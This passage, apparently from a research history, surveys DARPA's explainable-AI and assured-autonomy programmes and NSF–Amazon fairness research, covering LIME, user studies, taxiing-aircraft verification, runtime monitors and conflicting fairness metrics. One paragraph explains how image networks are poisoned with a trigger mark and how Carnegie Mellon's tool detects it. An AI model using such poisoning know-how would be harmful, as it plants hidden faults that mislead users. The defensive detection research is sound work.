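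A label can still mislead. The unit may also respond to plates and clocks, but researchers will only discover this if somebody has marked them in the images. A unit can also respond reliably to wheels without affecting the network's answer. Researchers can check for this by switching the unit off and seeing whether the answer changes.

Charles River Analytics based its whole approach on experiments of this kind. Its software identifies how a network represents concepts that the user has chosen, then systematically includes or removes them and measures the effect on the output. By 2019 the team had tried this on software that detects pedestrians and on a system that plays the Atari game Amidar. This method gives better evidence of what caused an output than overlap alone, though the user has to think of the right concepts first.

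### Simpler models and summaries

The third approach leaves the network alone and builds something simpler to stand in for it. The best-known tool is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016 and which DARPA cited as an example in its call. LIME explains one output at a time. It divides the truck image into parts and makes many copies with random parts hidden. For each copy, z, it records the network's score, f(z). It then looks for a simple formula, g(z), that gives nearly the same scores, by making this sum as small as possible:

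Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

The factor π(z) is larger for copies more like the original image, so the formula fits best near the case the user asked about. The result might be g = 0.05 + 0.6 × wheels + 0.3 × cargo + 0.02 × sky, where each word equals 1 if that part of the image is visible and 0 if it isn't. An analyst can see at once that the wheels mattered most.

A similar method works for a policy, the rule a drone or game-playing system uses to choose its actions. Researchers record the system's choices in thousands of situations and train a small decision tree to copy them. The tree might be "if fuel is low, return; if an obstacle is near, climb; otherwise continue". The researchers then check how often the tree and the original system agree in new situations. Even if they agree in 95 per cent of cases, the other 5 per cent may include the cases in which the drone crashes.

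A summary can also be a selection of important moments. A 2018 paper from the Berkeley team was about these "critical states", where the choice of action greatly affects the expected score. If a drone's estimated scores are 10 for flying straight on, 9.9 for turning right and 9.8 for turning left, the choice hardly matters and the operator can skip it. Near a power line, the estimates may be 10 for climbing and −50 for flying on, so operators learn more from watching what the drone does there. Two of the paper's authors, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, also led projects for Open Philanthropy, so explainable AI and alignment shared some researchers.

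*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that explaining a system through a stand-in works with whichever AI technique currently performs best, but that the explanation inherently differs from how the system operates. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, as the Dallas team proposed. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful, but the model may be less accurate or too large to follow.

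A more recent objection is that tools such as LIME blur the distinction between correlation and causation. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), they can even highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. This can happen when the tool is working correctly. Suppose one sensor measures a vehicle's heat plus the air temperature, and a second measures only the air temperature. A good program for detecting vehicles subtracts the second reading from the first. LIME would correctly give the second sensor a large negative weight, because the program's output depends on it. But air temperature alone is unrelated to whether a vehicle is there, so an analyst who reads the weight as a fact about vehicles rather than about the program will be misled.

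### How DARPA measured explanations

DARPA didn't think that software alone could judge an explanation, so it required experiments with people. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. It used categories of measurement that the psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, had helped to develop. Besides checking explanations against a list of criteria, the evaluators wanted to know about:

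- **Satisfaction:** whether users find an explanation clear, complete and useful.
- **Understanding:** whether they can predict what the system will do in a new situation.
- **Task performance:** whether an analyst with explanations makes better decisions than one without.
- **Appropriate trust:** whether users rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

The plan was to test the same system with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and to compare it with a leading system that couldn't produce explanations. Testing the three versions would show what the explanations added, and the comparison with the leading system would show whether the researchers had given up accuracy to get them.

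Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and it suggests quick tests of understanding. In one, users judge an explanation and then compare their judgement with an expert's list of its good and bad points.

DARPA seems to have scaled back two of its plans. In 2016 it wanted the government evaluator to define common test problems for the second phase, so that teams' results would be comparable. By 2019 Gunning and Aha described problems that the evaluator and the developers selected together. DARPA had also asked the psychology team for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. This model was still in the agency's budget plans in March 2019, but the schedule Gunning and Aha published that summer lists only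 a "theoretical model". A working version would have let developers test explanations without recruiting people each time.

### Three studies at Oregon State

In the first of several experiments at Oregon State University, 124 people watched an AI system play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the participants were divided into four groups. One group saw no explanations, and another saw heat maps of which parts of the game most influenced the system's choices. A third saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the system predicted from each action. The last group saw both the heat maps and the bars.

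Each person worked through 14 decisions in a session of about two hours. They predicted the system's next move, then saw the move and any explanation. At the end they wrote down how they thought the system worked, and the researchers scored what they wrote. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with none. The bars helped people predict moves more than the heat maps did, but every group's success varied widely from one decision to the next. There was no evidence that anyone improved with practice. This is discouraging for DARPA's operator, who needs to predict what a drone will do next more than to describe how it works.

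Dodge and colleagues suspected that people couldn't make sense of the system because it had no coherent model of the game. They built a second system, for a game based on StarCraft II, that plans by predicting several moves ahead. Eleven students saw these predictions as a branching diagram, and eleven others saw a version of the display without any look-ahead. The first group drew on the explanations in 48 statements about the system's reasoning, and the second group did so in 20. These counts show that the students used the explanations, but not whether their statements were correct, and the sample was small.

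The researchers next gave one group a procedure adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for soldiers to discuss what happened in an exercise. People in this group said what they expected the system to do, watched it play, described what had happened and why, and suggested changes. Another group had the same explanations but no procedure. Both groups looked for ten flaws in the system's reasoning. People with the procedure filed 13.2 problem reports on average, compared with 6.3 for the others (p < 0.0001, so chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap).

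That number alone isn't impressive, because more reports will usually catch more flaws. But a larger share of the reports were also correct, which guesswork wouldn't explain. Both groups saw the same explanations, so the experiment shows that the procedure helped but not how much the explanations contributed. Dodge and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat explanation as a form of teaching, with exercises and learning goals, rather than as something a system delivers.

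### What worked by 2021

By July 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies. Around 10,800 of them had worked without supervision, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

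These findings partly support critics who say that explanations raise trust without improving decisions. People generally liked explanations but benefited from them only under certain conditions. A developer who measured only satisfaction could easily mistake a useless explanation for a successful one, but DARPA had planned from the start to measure performance and appropriate trust separately. Explanations that help most when the AI is wrong are also what an analyst sorting through false alarms needs. Turek's summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so it is hard to tell how often the benefit would justify the extra effort.

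The same problem affects one of the programme's reported successes, a self-driving system built by Berkeley researchers that accepts advice from people as written rules. Turek reported that accepting advice improved safety and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. The safety result matters more, because higher trust is only good if the car is safe enough to justify it.

Rutgers and GE Healthcare tested AI explanations on radiologists. Their software looked for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, and explained each answer with similar images from its training data. The radiologists were better at predicting the software's answer than at identifying the condition. They had evidently learned how the software behaved, which was one of DARPA's aims, but this doesn't show that their diagnoses improved.

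The most convincing success was in security. An attacker can "poison" a network by adding training images that contain a small mark, so that it later gives a wrong answer whenever the mark appears. Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool that alters images to reveal what the mark probably looks like, and a person can then test the suspected mark on the network. As of September 2020, people with this tool detected poisoned networks better than the best automated systems. The researchers also found that an approximate copy of the mark triggered wrong answers, so people other than the original attacker could exploit the weakness.

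Somebody who inspects a network for poisoning is closer to an engineer than to the analyst or drone operator DARPA originally had in mind as a user. Turek's list of users had grown accordingly to include developers, policymakers and regulators as well as service members.

In the same slides, Turek discussed decisions that have no right answer, such as choices between several bad options under time pressure. He proposed giving people and machines the same difficult scenarios and computing a score, which he called "alignment", for how closely a machine's choices match those of trusted human decision-makers.

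## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on 16 August 2017, a year after its call for research on explainable AI. This second programme was about how to show that machines with learned components are safe, and its main examples were driverless vehicles and drones.

### Why approval goes out of date

To get a new braking system approved, engineers usually follow a prescribed design process and then test the finished product. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said the approval standards mostly cover systems with a person in control. They are also written for systems that "do not learn and evolve" once in service, so they don't cover a drone whose neural network keeps learning.

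Learned components are hard to assure even if they don't change after training. In slides from August 2017, DARPA compared an electronic braking system operated by the driver's pedal with one in which a trained network uses camera images of the road to control the brakes. DARPA thought engineers could assure the first system but not the second, because a system trained on data can behave in ways its designers can't predict.

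A simpler standard, letting a self-driving car onto the road once it had no more accidents per mile than human drivers, would require too much test driving. Engineers need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million trials. DARPA quoted a RAND Corporation estimate that the driving would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulated trials are cheaper, but DARPA thought they gave very little confidence about rare disasters.

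DARPA proposed continual assurance, in which engineers assure a system's safety and correct functioning "provisionally at design time" and then keep evaluating both as the system and its surroundings change. The programme covered learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, which are machines, such as drones, with at least one component that learns from data. These include machines whose neural networks finish learning before they go into service.

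What DARPA called "conditional evidence" connects the three parts of the research. For example, a proof that a drone lands safely may hold only in winds below 10 metres per second. Researchers in the first part produce such proofs and better tests during design. Those in the second build monitors that measure the wind in flight. Those in the third build assurance cases that software can re-evaluate when the wind rises, so that the drone or its operator can act.

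### Schedule, money and vehicles

DARPA published the call itself on 18 August 2017, with a deadline in October. It planned three phases, one of 18 months and two of 15, running from May 2018 to April 2022. By May 2022 William Martin was leading the programme for DARPA instead of Neema.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for the programme in fiscal year 2018, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million in 2020. The total, $58.8 million, is close to the $62.3 million for Explainable AI over the same three years.

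In the first phase, research teams tried out their methods on three vehicles, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

| Vehicle | Evaluation team | Research teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Taxi along the centre line and avoid obstacles |
| Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
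| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map |

The software company Galois led another team, with researchers from Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. Galois wrote in *Assured Learning* that civil aviation's safety rules made it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to use current neural networks in flight control. It planned to train networks to be provably correct, generate tests automatically, and write monitors in Copilot, a programming language it had created with NASA.

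DARPA also gave applicants illustrative numerical targets for the final phase, of a kind that is hard to imagine for value learning. Verification should work on systems with 100 dimensions (roughly, 100 numbers that describe the system's state) and four to six learned components. Monitors should use less than 10 per cent of a system's computing resources. An assurance case should handle 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence. Engineers should need a thousandth as many physical trials, or 10 to 100 instead of 10,000 to 100,000.

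### Proving a limit on a network's output

Verification tools calculate a bound on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. Take a tiny network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two units:

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose the specification is that y must never exceed 0.6. The quickest method bounds each term separately. The first term is at most 0.5, when x is 1, and the second is at most 0.5, when x is 0. The sum is therefore at most 1, which is true but too loose to prove a limit of 0.6. The bound is loose because the calculation allows x to be 1 in one term and 0 in the other.

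One remedy is to split the range at x = 0.5. Below that point the first term is zero and the second is at most 0.5. Above it the second term is zero and the first is at most 0.5. In both cases y ≤ 0.5, so the network meets its specification for every possible input.

Another remedy is to bound each term with a straight line in x. Between 0 and 1, the first term is never more than 0.5x, and the second is never more than 0.5(1 − x). The two lines add up to 0.5 for every x, which proves the limit without splitting. Lines alone are rarely enough for larger networks, so the best tools combine them with splitting.

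*NNV* (2020) describes Vanderbilt's verification tool, which represents all the values a network could produce as geometric shapes called star sets and calculates how each layer transforms them. In exact mode, the tool splits a set wherever a unit could be either zero or positive. In the faster mode, it encloses the possible values in a somewhat larger set, so it may raise false alarms. For a vehicle, star sets also preserve the relationship between the vehicle's state and its steering commands.

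The computation needed for splitting grows quickly because, in the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 30 units can produce more than a billion.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

For the programme, Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-written program then uses those estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

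In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator, using Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit to look for failures rather than trying to prove that the system met this requirement. They varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and ran each simulation for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the line, they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then required it to stay there. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet succeeded 55 per cent of the time and left the runway 9 per cent of the time.

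Boeing hadn't told the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the causes of TaxiNet's failures themselves. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the markings. On clear afternoons, its results were erratic even though the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped. They also reran the failures with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The aircraft succeeded every time, so the network had caused all the failures.

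Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82 per cent. A version trained with many more images from around the crossing reached 86 per cent and left the runway in 0.5 per cent of runs, but it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. This is a small example of the problem DARPA started with, which is that engineers can't assume old test results still hold after a network learns something new. In another trial, the researchers trained the 82 per cent version further on 20 per cent more images, all of the crossing, and its success rate fell to 73 per cent.

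Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14 per cent failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype. They had funding from both NSF and DARPA, and they cited the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) research agenda on the need for rigorous design methods. The citation shows that people in DARPA's programme knew the agenda, though a single citation is weak evidence of contact between the two communities.

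### A proof about taxiing

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford verified a camera-based taxiing system by replacing the camera with a second network, trained to generate runway pictures, and joining it to the steering network. Santa Cruz and Shoukry took a similar approach to landing a year later, but their second network performed a geometric calculation. The Stanford generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle, and two more numbers that accounted for other differences between pictures. The combined network therefore had only four inputs, which existing tools could handle, and the researchers proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre.

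The Stanford proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces shadows, the proof doesn't cover a real camera image that contains one.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that the researchers also had to simplify the task a great deal. They shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which reduced the input from 216,000 numbers to 128. They then replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitated it. Their guarantee therefore applied to a much simpler system than the one Boeing built.

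### Monitoring in operation

On Boeing's test aircraft, researchers tried software that detects unusual inputs and chooses a safe response. When the software detected an obstacle during taxiing, the aircraft went around it. When something blocked the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA wrote that the technologies were capable of "provably enhancing system safety". Because it reported no failure rate or number of trials, the exercise shows that such responses are possible on a real aircraft, but not how reliable they are.

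HRL Laboratories worked on a vehicle with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The vehicle's software sorted the measured points into ground and everything else to find obstacles. HRL combined computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model with a monitor that measures how far the real system departs from that model. This approach resembles André Platzer's 2015 project for FLI, whose proofs also depend on a model of the machine's motion.

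The undersea vehicle had to inspect a structure on the seafloor. Previously, operators would have needed detailed, multi-step instructions and several missions. With learned components, the vehicle did the job in one mission with only basic guidance. DARPA reported that this significantly reduced the time and energy required, but again gave no figures. The result is mainly evidence of usefulness, since finishing one mission quickly does not show that the vehicle will be safe on the next.

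Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied the safety question in simulation, with a vehicle that follows an underwater pipeline and looks for cracks. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), a trained network steers the vehicle, making a decision every two seconds. It uses estimates of the vehicle's heading and of its distance from the pipe, measured at right angles to the heading. If the vehicle is 10 metres from the pipe but pointing 60 degrees away from the pipe's direction, the sensor reads 20 metres because it measures along a slant. The heading estimate also lags during turns, so the network may steer using wrong information.

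A proof about this controller depends on assumptions, such as where the vehicle starts and how it responds to steering. For each assumption, the researchers built a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and then they combined the estimates. Suppose one monitor gives 95 per cent and another 90 per cent. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be as low as 85 per cent, because the 5 and 10 per cent chances of failure add up if the two assumptions never fail together, and they might not.

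The combined monitors predicted safety violations in the simulations. But a low number means only that the proof may no longer apply. The vehicle could still be safe, and engineers have to decide at what point it should abandon its mission and surface.

### Assurance cases that change

An assurance case is traditionally a document that engineers finish before a system enters service, but DARPA wanted one that software could update. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) proposes expressing part of the case as a probability, such as that of a taxiing aircraft staying close enough to the centre line. Its example is an unmanned aircraft whose network has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, making it far larger than the networks the Stanford researchers could verify.

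Suppose engineers are 99 per cent confident that the network's position estimates are reliable. A monitor raises an alarm 1 per cent of the time when the estimates are reliable and 50 per cent of the time when they aren't. After one alarm, the engineers' confidence should drop to about 66 per cent. After a second, independent alarm, it should drop to about 4 per cent, and the aircraft should probably stop.

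The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to establish. Two alarms a fraction of a second apart may both come from the same patch of glare, in which case the second adds almost no information. The starting figure of 99 per cent usually comes from tests in conditions that engineers thought of in advance.

A second example is an assurance case that Charles Hartsell and colleagues built in 2021 for the BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle that tracks pipelines while avoiding rocks and plants. According to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), they identified possible hazards and argued that the risk from each was as low as reasonably practicable, a common standard in safety engineering. They combined this argument with a template called ReSonAte, designed for estimating risk while a system is running. Such a case can reflect changes in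 a known hazard but can't include one that nobody listed. The same problem had motivated Thomas Dietterich's FLI project on "unknown unknowns".

### What the teams could not prove

Neema said after the first phase that important work remained before these technologies could be used in the real world. One severe obstacle was network size, as the Stanford researchers' tiny pictures show. Vanderbilt's team later added a method to its tool that works better on large networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The method uses conformal prediction, which Dietterich had planned to build on, and gives only probabilistic guarantees. A guarantee that holds 99.9 per cent of the time still leaves thousands of exceptions for an aircraft that may see millions of pictures.

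The other main problem, which faster computers won't solve, is that nobody can write a full specification for perception. "Stay within 1.5 metres of the line" is precise, but "recognise the line" isn't, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a runway. Researchers often substitute a narrower requirement, that the network's answer must not change when every pixel changes slightly. This is easy to write down and can sometimes be proved. But if a network mistakes a lorry for open road, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake when the pixels change slightly. In the terms of FLI's agenda, this would be a validity problem.

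*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a way around this, using TaxiNet as an example. The researchers left out the network and analysed the steering program with a simplified model of the aircraft's motion. They calculated which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can use the result as a requirement for the network, or as a monitor that checks its estimates during taxiing. They no longer have to define a runway in pixels, but they still have to check whether the real network meets the requirement. For a network of TaxiNet's size, that mostly means testing it.

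The TaxiNet tests and the Pennsylvania simulations both used networks that had finished training. They therefore dealt mainly with changing surroundings, and less with the harder case Neema had described, a system that keeps learning while in use.

In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credited the programme with advances in formal methods and monitoring, but thought it was still unclear how these methods fitted into the ordinary process of designing, buying and maintaining a system. They also reviewed research on AI safety and value alignment, which they said FLI and MIRI supported. They thought this research concentrated on agents in artificial environments and left a gap between theory and physical robots.

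DARPA still thought the problem was far from solved when it announced a successor programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, in June 2022. The announcement, in Space Daily's *DARPA's ANSR to Improving Trustworthy AI* (2022), described high levels of autonomy as still "elusive" despite better assurance technology. DARPA now wanted researchers to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, in which a program follows explicit rules. Such programs are easier to assure but cope badly with real-world uncertainty.

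### Verification in 2025 and 2026

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a competition in neural-network verification among the programme's achievements. This is probably VNN-COMP, which has run every year since 2020 and has organisers from Vanderbilt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois. It combines linear bounds with splitting. Vanderbilt's NNV came fifth. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

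Verification of systems that use cameras has improved, but slowly. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied an emergency braking system that relies on a camera. They divided the possible starting conditions into small cells, simulated many runs from each, and marked the whole cell unsafe if any run ended badly. For the remaining cells, they calculated bounds on everything the system could do, and split a cell further when the bounds were too loose.

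With grey images and an existing image generator, the best earlier tool had left 38 per cent of the conditions undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them. They also decided more than 80 per cent of conditions with colour images, for which nobody had published results. A condition found to be unsafe counts as decided, so these figures measure the power of the method, not the safety of the brakes.

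They also designed a new image generator for the colour version. Each extra input that varies its images is a physical quantity with a stated range, and a proof covers every combination within those ranges. In earlier generators these inputs have no physical meaning, so engineers can't tell which weather or lighting a proof covers. Even with the new generator, a proof applies to a real car only to the extent that the generated images match what its camera sees.

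## The fairness programme of the National Science Foundation and Amazon

In March 2019, while both DARPA programmes were running, NSF announced a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, which itself sells AI systems. Prem Natarajan, a vice president in the group behind Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, wrote in *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* that each partner planned to commit up to $10 million over three years.

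### From a mixed call to fairness alone

NSF had tried a smaller partnership a few months earlier. In its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2018), the agency and the Partnership on AI offered up to 15 exploratory grants of up to $300,000 each. The Partnership is a group that Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others set up in 2016 to study good practice in AI. The first topic listed in the letter was the safety, robustness and accountability of AI systems, and the second was bias and fairness. In late 2018, then, NSF still thought safety and fairness could go in one call, much as the National Science and Technology Council had in 2016.

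The programme with Amazon kept fairness, explanation and accountability but dropped safety as a research topic. In the synopsis of the first call, NSF (2019) mentions safety only as one of AI's benefits. Todd Leen was an NSF contact for both calls, so a change of staff doesn't explain the narrower scope. A likelier reason is that fairness was the interest NSF and Amazon shared.

NSF suggested that researchers design algorithms that adjust to differences between groups, prove that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, or develop statistical tests that detect bias while a system is running. These tests resemble the runtime monitors in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, and NSF's interest in explaining a model's reasoning overlaps with DARPA's Explainable AI programme. But DARPA wanted users to trust a system only as far as it deserved, whereas NSF and Amazon wrote that their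 projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That goal suits Amazon better than DARPA's would, because Amazon sells AI systems.

The 2019 call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, with budgets of $750,000 to $1.25 million each. By the third call, NSF (2021) had lowered the range to $600,000 to $1 million and expected to make 10 to 12 awards. NSF made 10 awards in the first round, which ExecutiveBiz dates to March 2020. It made 11 in 2021 and 13 in 2022, for a total of 34. These were nearly as many projects as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded in 2015, and they received almost three times the money.

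### How NSF kept Amazon out of the selection

NSF ran its usual merit review. Amazon could not read the proposals or observe the reviewers, but it learned how many proposals arrived, how many organisations sent them and how the ratings were distributed. Once NSF had chosen the winners, it gave Amazon their names and budgets. Each team then received an NSF grant for part of its budget and a separate contract or gift from Amazon for the rest.

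Public lists of the awards can understate their size. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the amounts on NSF's own site leave out Amazon's share. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* lists $331,698 for a project at Michigan State University, although the smallest budget NSF allowed was $600,000. That figure is probably NSF's share alone.

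Amazon's researchers could advise a team only if the team agreed, and the team didn't have to take the advice. Teams had to publish their results promptly and release their software under licences that let companies build it into closed products. NSF and Amazon both received a free, non-exclusive licence to any inventions. Amazon could also ask for reports, calls and site visits, and teams had to send someone to two meetings a year. One of these meetings was to be at Amazon, according to *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, Government Technology's reprint of a 2019 Seattle Times article.

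Under these rules, Amazon had no say over who won but had some contact with the winners afterwards. Each partner managed its own payments at its own discretion.

### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a court uses a program that flags people it expects to be arrested again. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who really will be arrested again. Researchers often use one of three requirements:

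- **Demographic parity:** the program flags the same share of each group, so P(flagged) is equal across groups.
- **Equal error rates:** the program makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate, FPR, is P(flagged | not rearrested). The false negative rate, FNR, is P(not flagged | rearrested).
- **Predictive parity:** a flag is equally reliable in each group. This reliability is the positive predictive value, PPV, or P(rearrested | flagged).

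All three sound reasonable, but they conflict when base rates differ. In a group of N people, pN will be arrested again, and the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. It wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR people. Among all the people it flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must be (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is an example with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups:

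| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 (p = 0.5) | 200 (p = 0.2) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 0.20 | 40 of 800, or 0.05 |
| Share of group flagged | 50 per cent | 20 per cent |

Among people who won't be arrested again, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The program meets predictive parity but fails the other two requirements. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would raise its false negative rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so the program would miss 400 of the 500 people it is meant to find.

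A 2016 dispute made this conflict well known. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because each side used a different definition of fairness.

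Better engineering can reduce the conflict but can't remove it unless the program stops making mistakes. The formula also takes the base rate, p, as given. If police arrest people in one group more often for the same behaviour, the base rate partly measures policing, and a program can formally meet a fairness requirement while repeating the bias in the data.

In 2019 NSF listed proofs that measures of fairness can conflict as a research topic. In its 2021 call it wrote that different measures may lead to different conclusions and that the choice among them "goes beyond the technology domain". It wanted policymakers, product developers and people from the justice system to inform that choice. The basic results date from 2016, so in this case the research came before the funder's wording.

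### Three projects

The three projects below are about medicine, homelessness and the public's role in finding bias. One of the two studies in the last project acknowledges the programme by name. The other work closely matches NSF's descriptions of its awards, so it probably had the same support.

Doctors often use models that take a patient's age or sex into account, on the assumption that more information can only help. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) tested this assumption by training two models to screen for sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep), one with age and sex and one without. Including age and sex lowered the overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent. For women under 30 it fell from 38.1 to 26.8 per cent, but it rose from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent for men under 30.

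The researchers explained one cause with an invented example in which a disease affects young men and old women, but not young women or old men. A simple model can only add a fixed amount of risk for being young and another for being female, so it gives the highest risk to young women, who are all healthy. A model without age and sex calls everyone healthy and makes 50 mistakes among 101 people. The personalised model makes only 24 mistakes, but all of them come from wrongly calling the 24 young women ill.

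Suriyakumar and colleagues proposed two conditions for the "fair use" of personal data. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a model that doesn't use the data, and no group should get better predictions by claiming to be a different group. A hospital can check the first condition by training one extra model without the data. If the condition fails for a group, the hospital can use the extra model for that group. This approach partly avoids the conflict between formulas because it compares each group's predictions with those the same group would otherwise have received.

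The sleep apnoea figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the increases amount to roughly one of the 49 men under 30 and three of the 123 women over 60. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues saw the same effects on test data, and found that personalisation often failed to help at least one group in other clinical tasks.

In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022), Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues studied a regional system with three services for homeless households: emergency shelter, rapid rehousing and transitional housing. There isn't enough of the best service for everyone. The researchers used earlier estimates of each household's chance of successfully leaving homelessness with each service.

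They then compared two ways of judging whether an allocation is fair. "Improvement" is how much better off a household is than it would be with its worst service, and "regret" is how much worse off it is than it would be with its best. Suppose families have a 40 per cent chance of success with their worst service and 80 per cent with their best, while single adults have 50 and 70 per cent. The city's allocation gives families an average chance of 65 per cent and single adults 60 per cent. Families have gained 25 points over their worst service and single adults only 10, so the allocation seems to favour families when judged by improvement. But families are 15 points below their best service and single adults only 10, so it seems to favour single adults when judged by regret.

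Mashiat and colleagues proved that an allocation can equalise both measures only if the average gap between best and worst options is the same in the two groups. In the real records, one measure showed the system favouring households with children, and the other showed it favouring those without. The individual chances are estimates, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a household with a different service, but the proof doesn't depend on them. Because the two measures can conflict, a city has to decide what it owes people before it can measure whether it is being fair.

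**Audits by the public.** Carnegie Mellon University won three of the 11 awards in 2021 (Spice, 2021, *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards*). One was for organising large groups of ordinary users to look for bias, since people often notice problems that affect them before a company's engineers do. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system for this. Over three weeks, 45 people used it to test software that generates images from text, and 10 people who work on such software at companies then reviewed their reports in interviews. The system helped users notice possible harms and describe them in ways the companies' staff could act on, but the interviews can't show whether anyone later fixed the problems.

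Companies may have little incentive to fix fairness problems. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), the study that acknowledges NSF and Amazon, draws on interviews and workshops with 23 people at 17 companies. Where fairness work had little support, staff attached it to things their employer already required, such as privacy reviews, though they worried that this compromised the work. Open Philanthropy similarly suspected that some FLI applicants had described their usual research as AI safety.

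### The objection to Amazon's money

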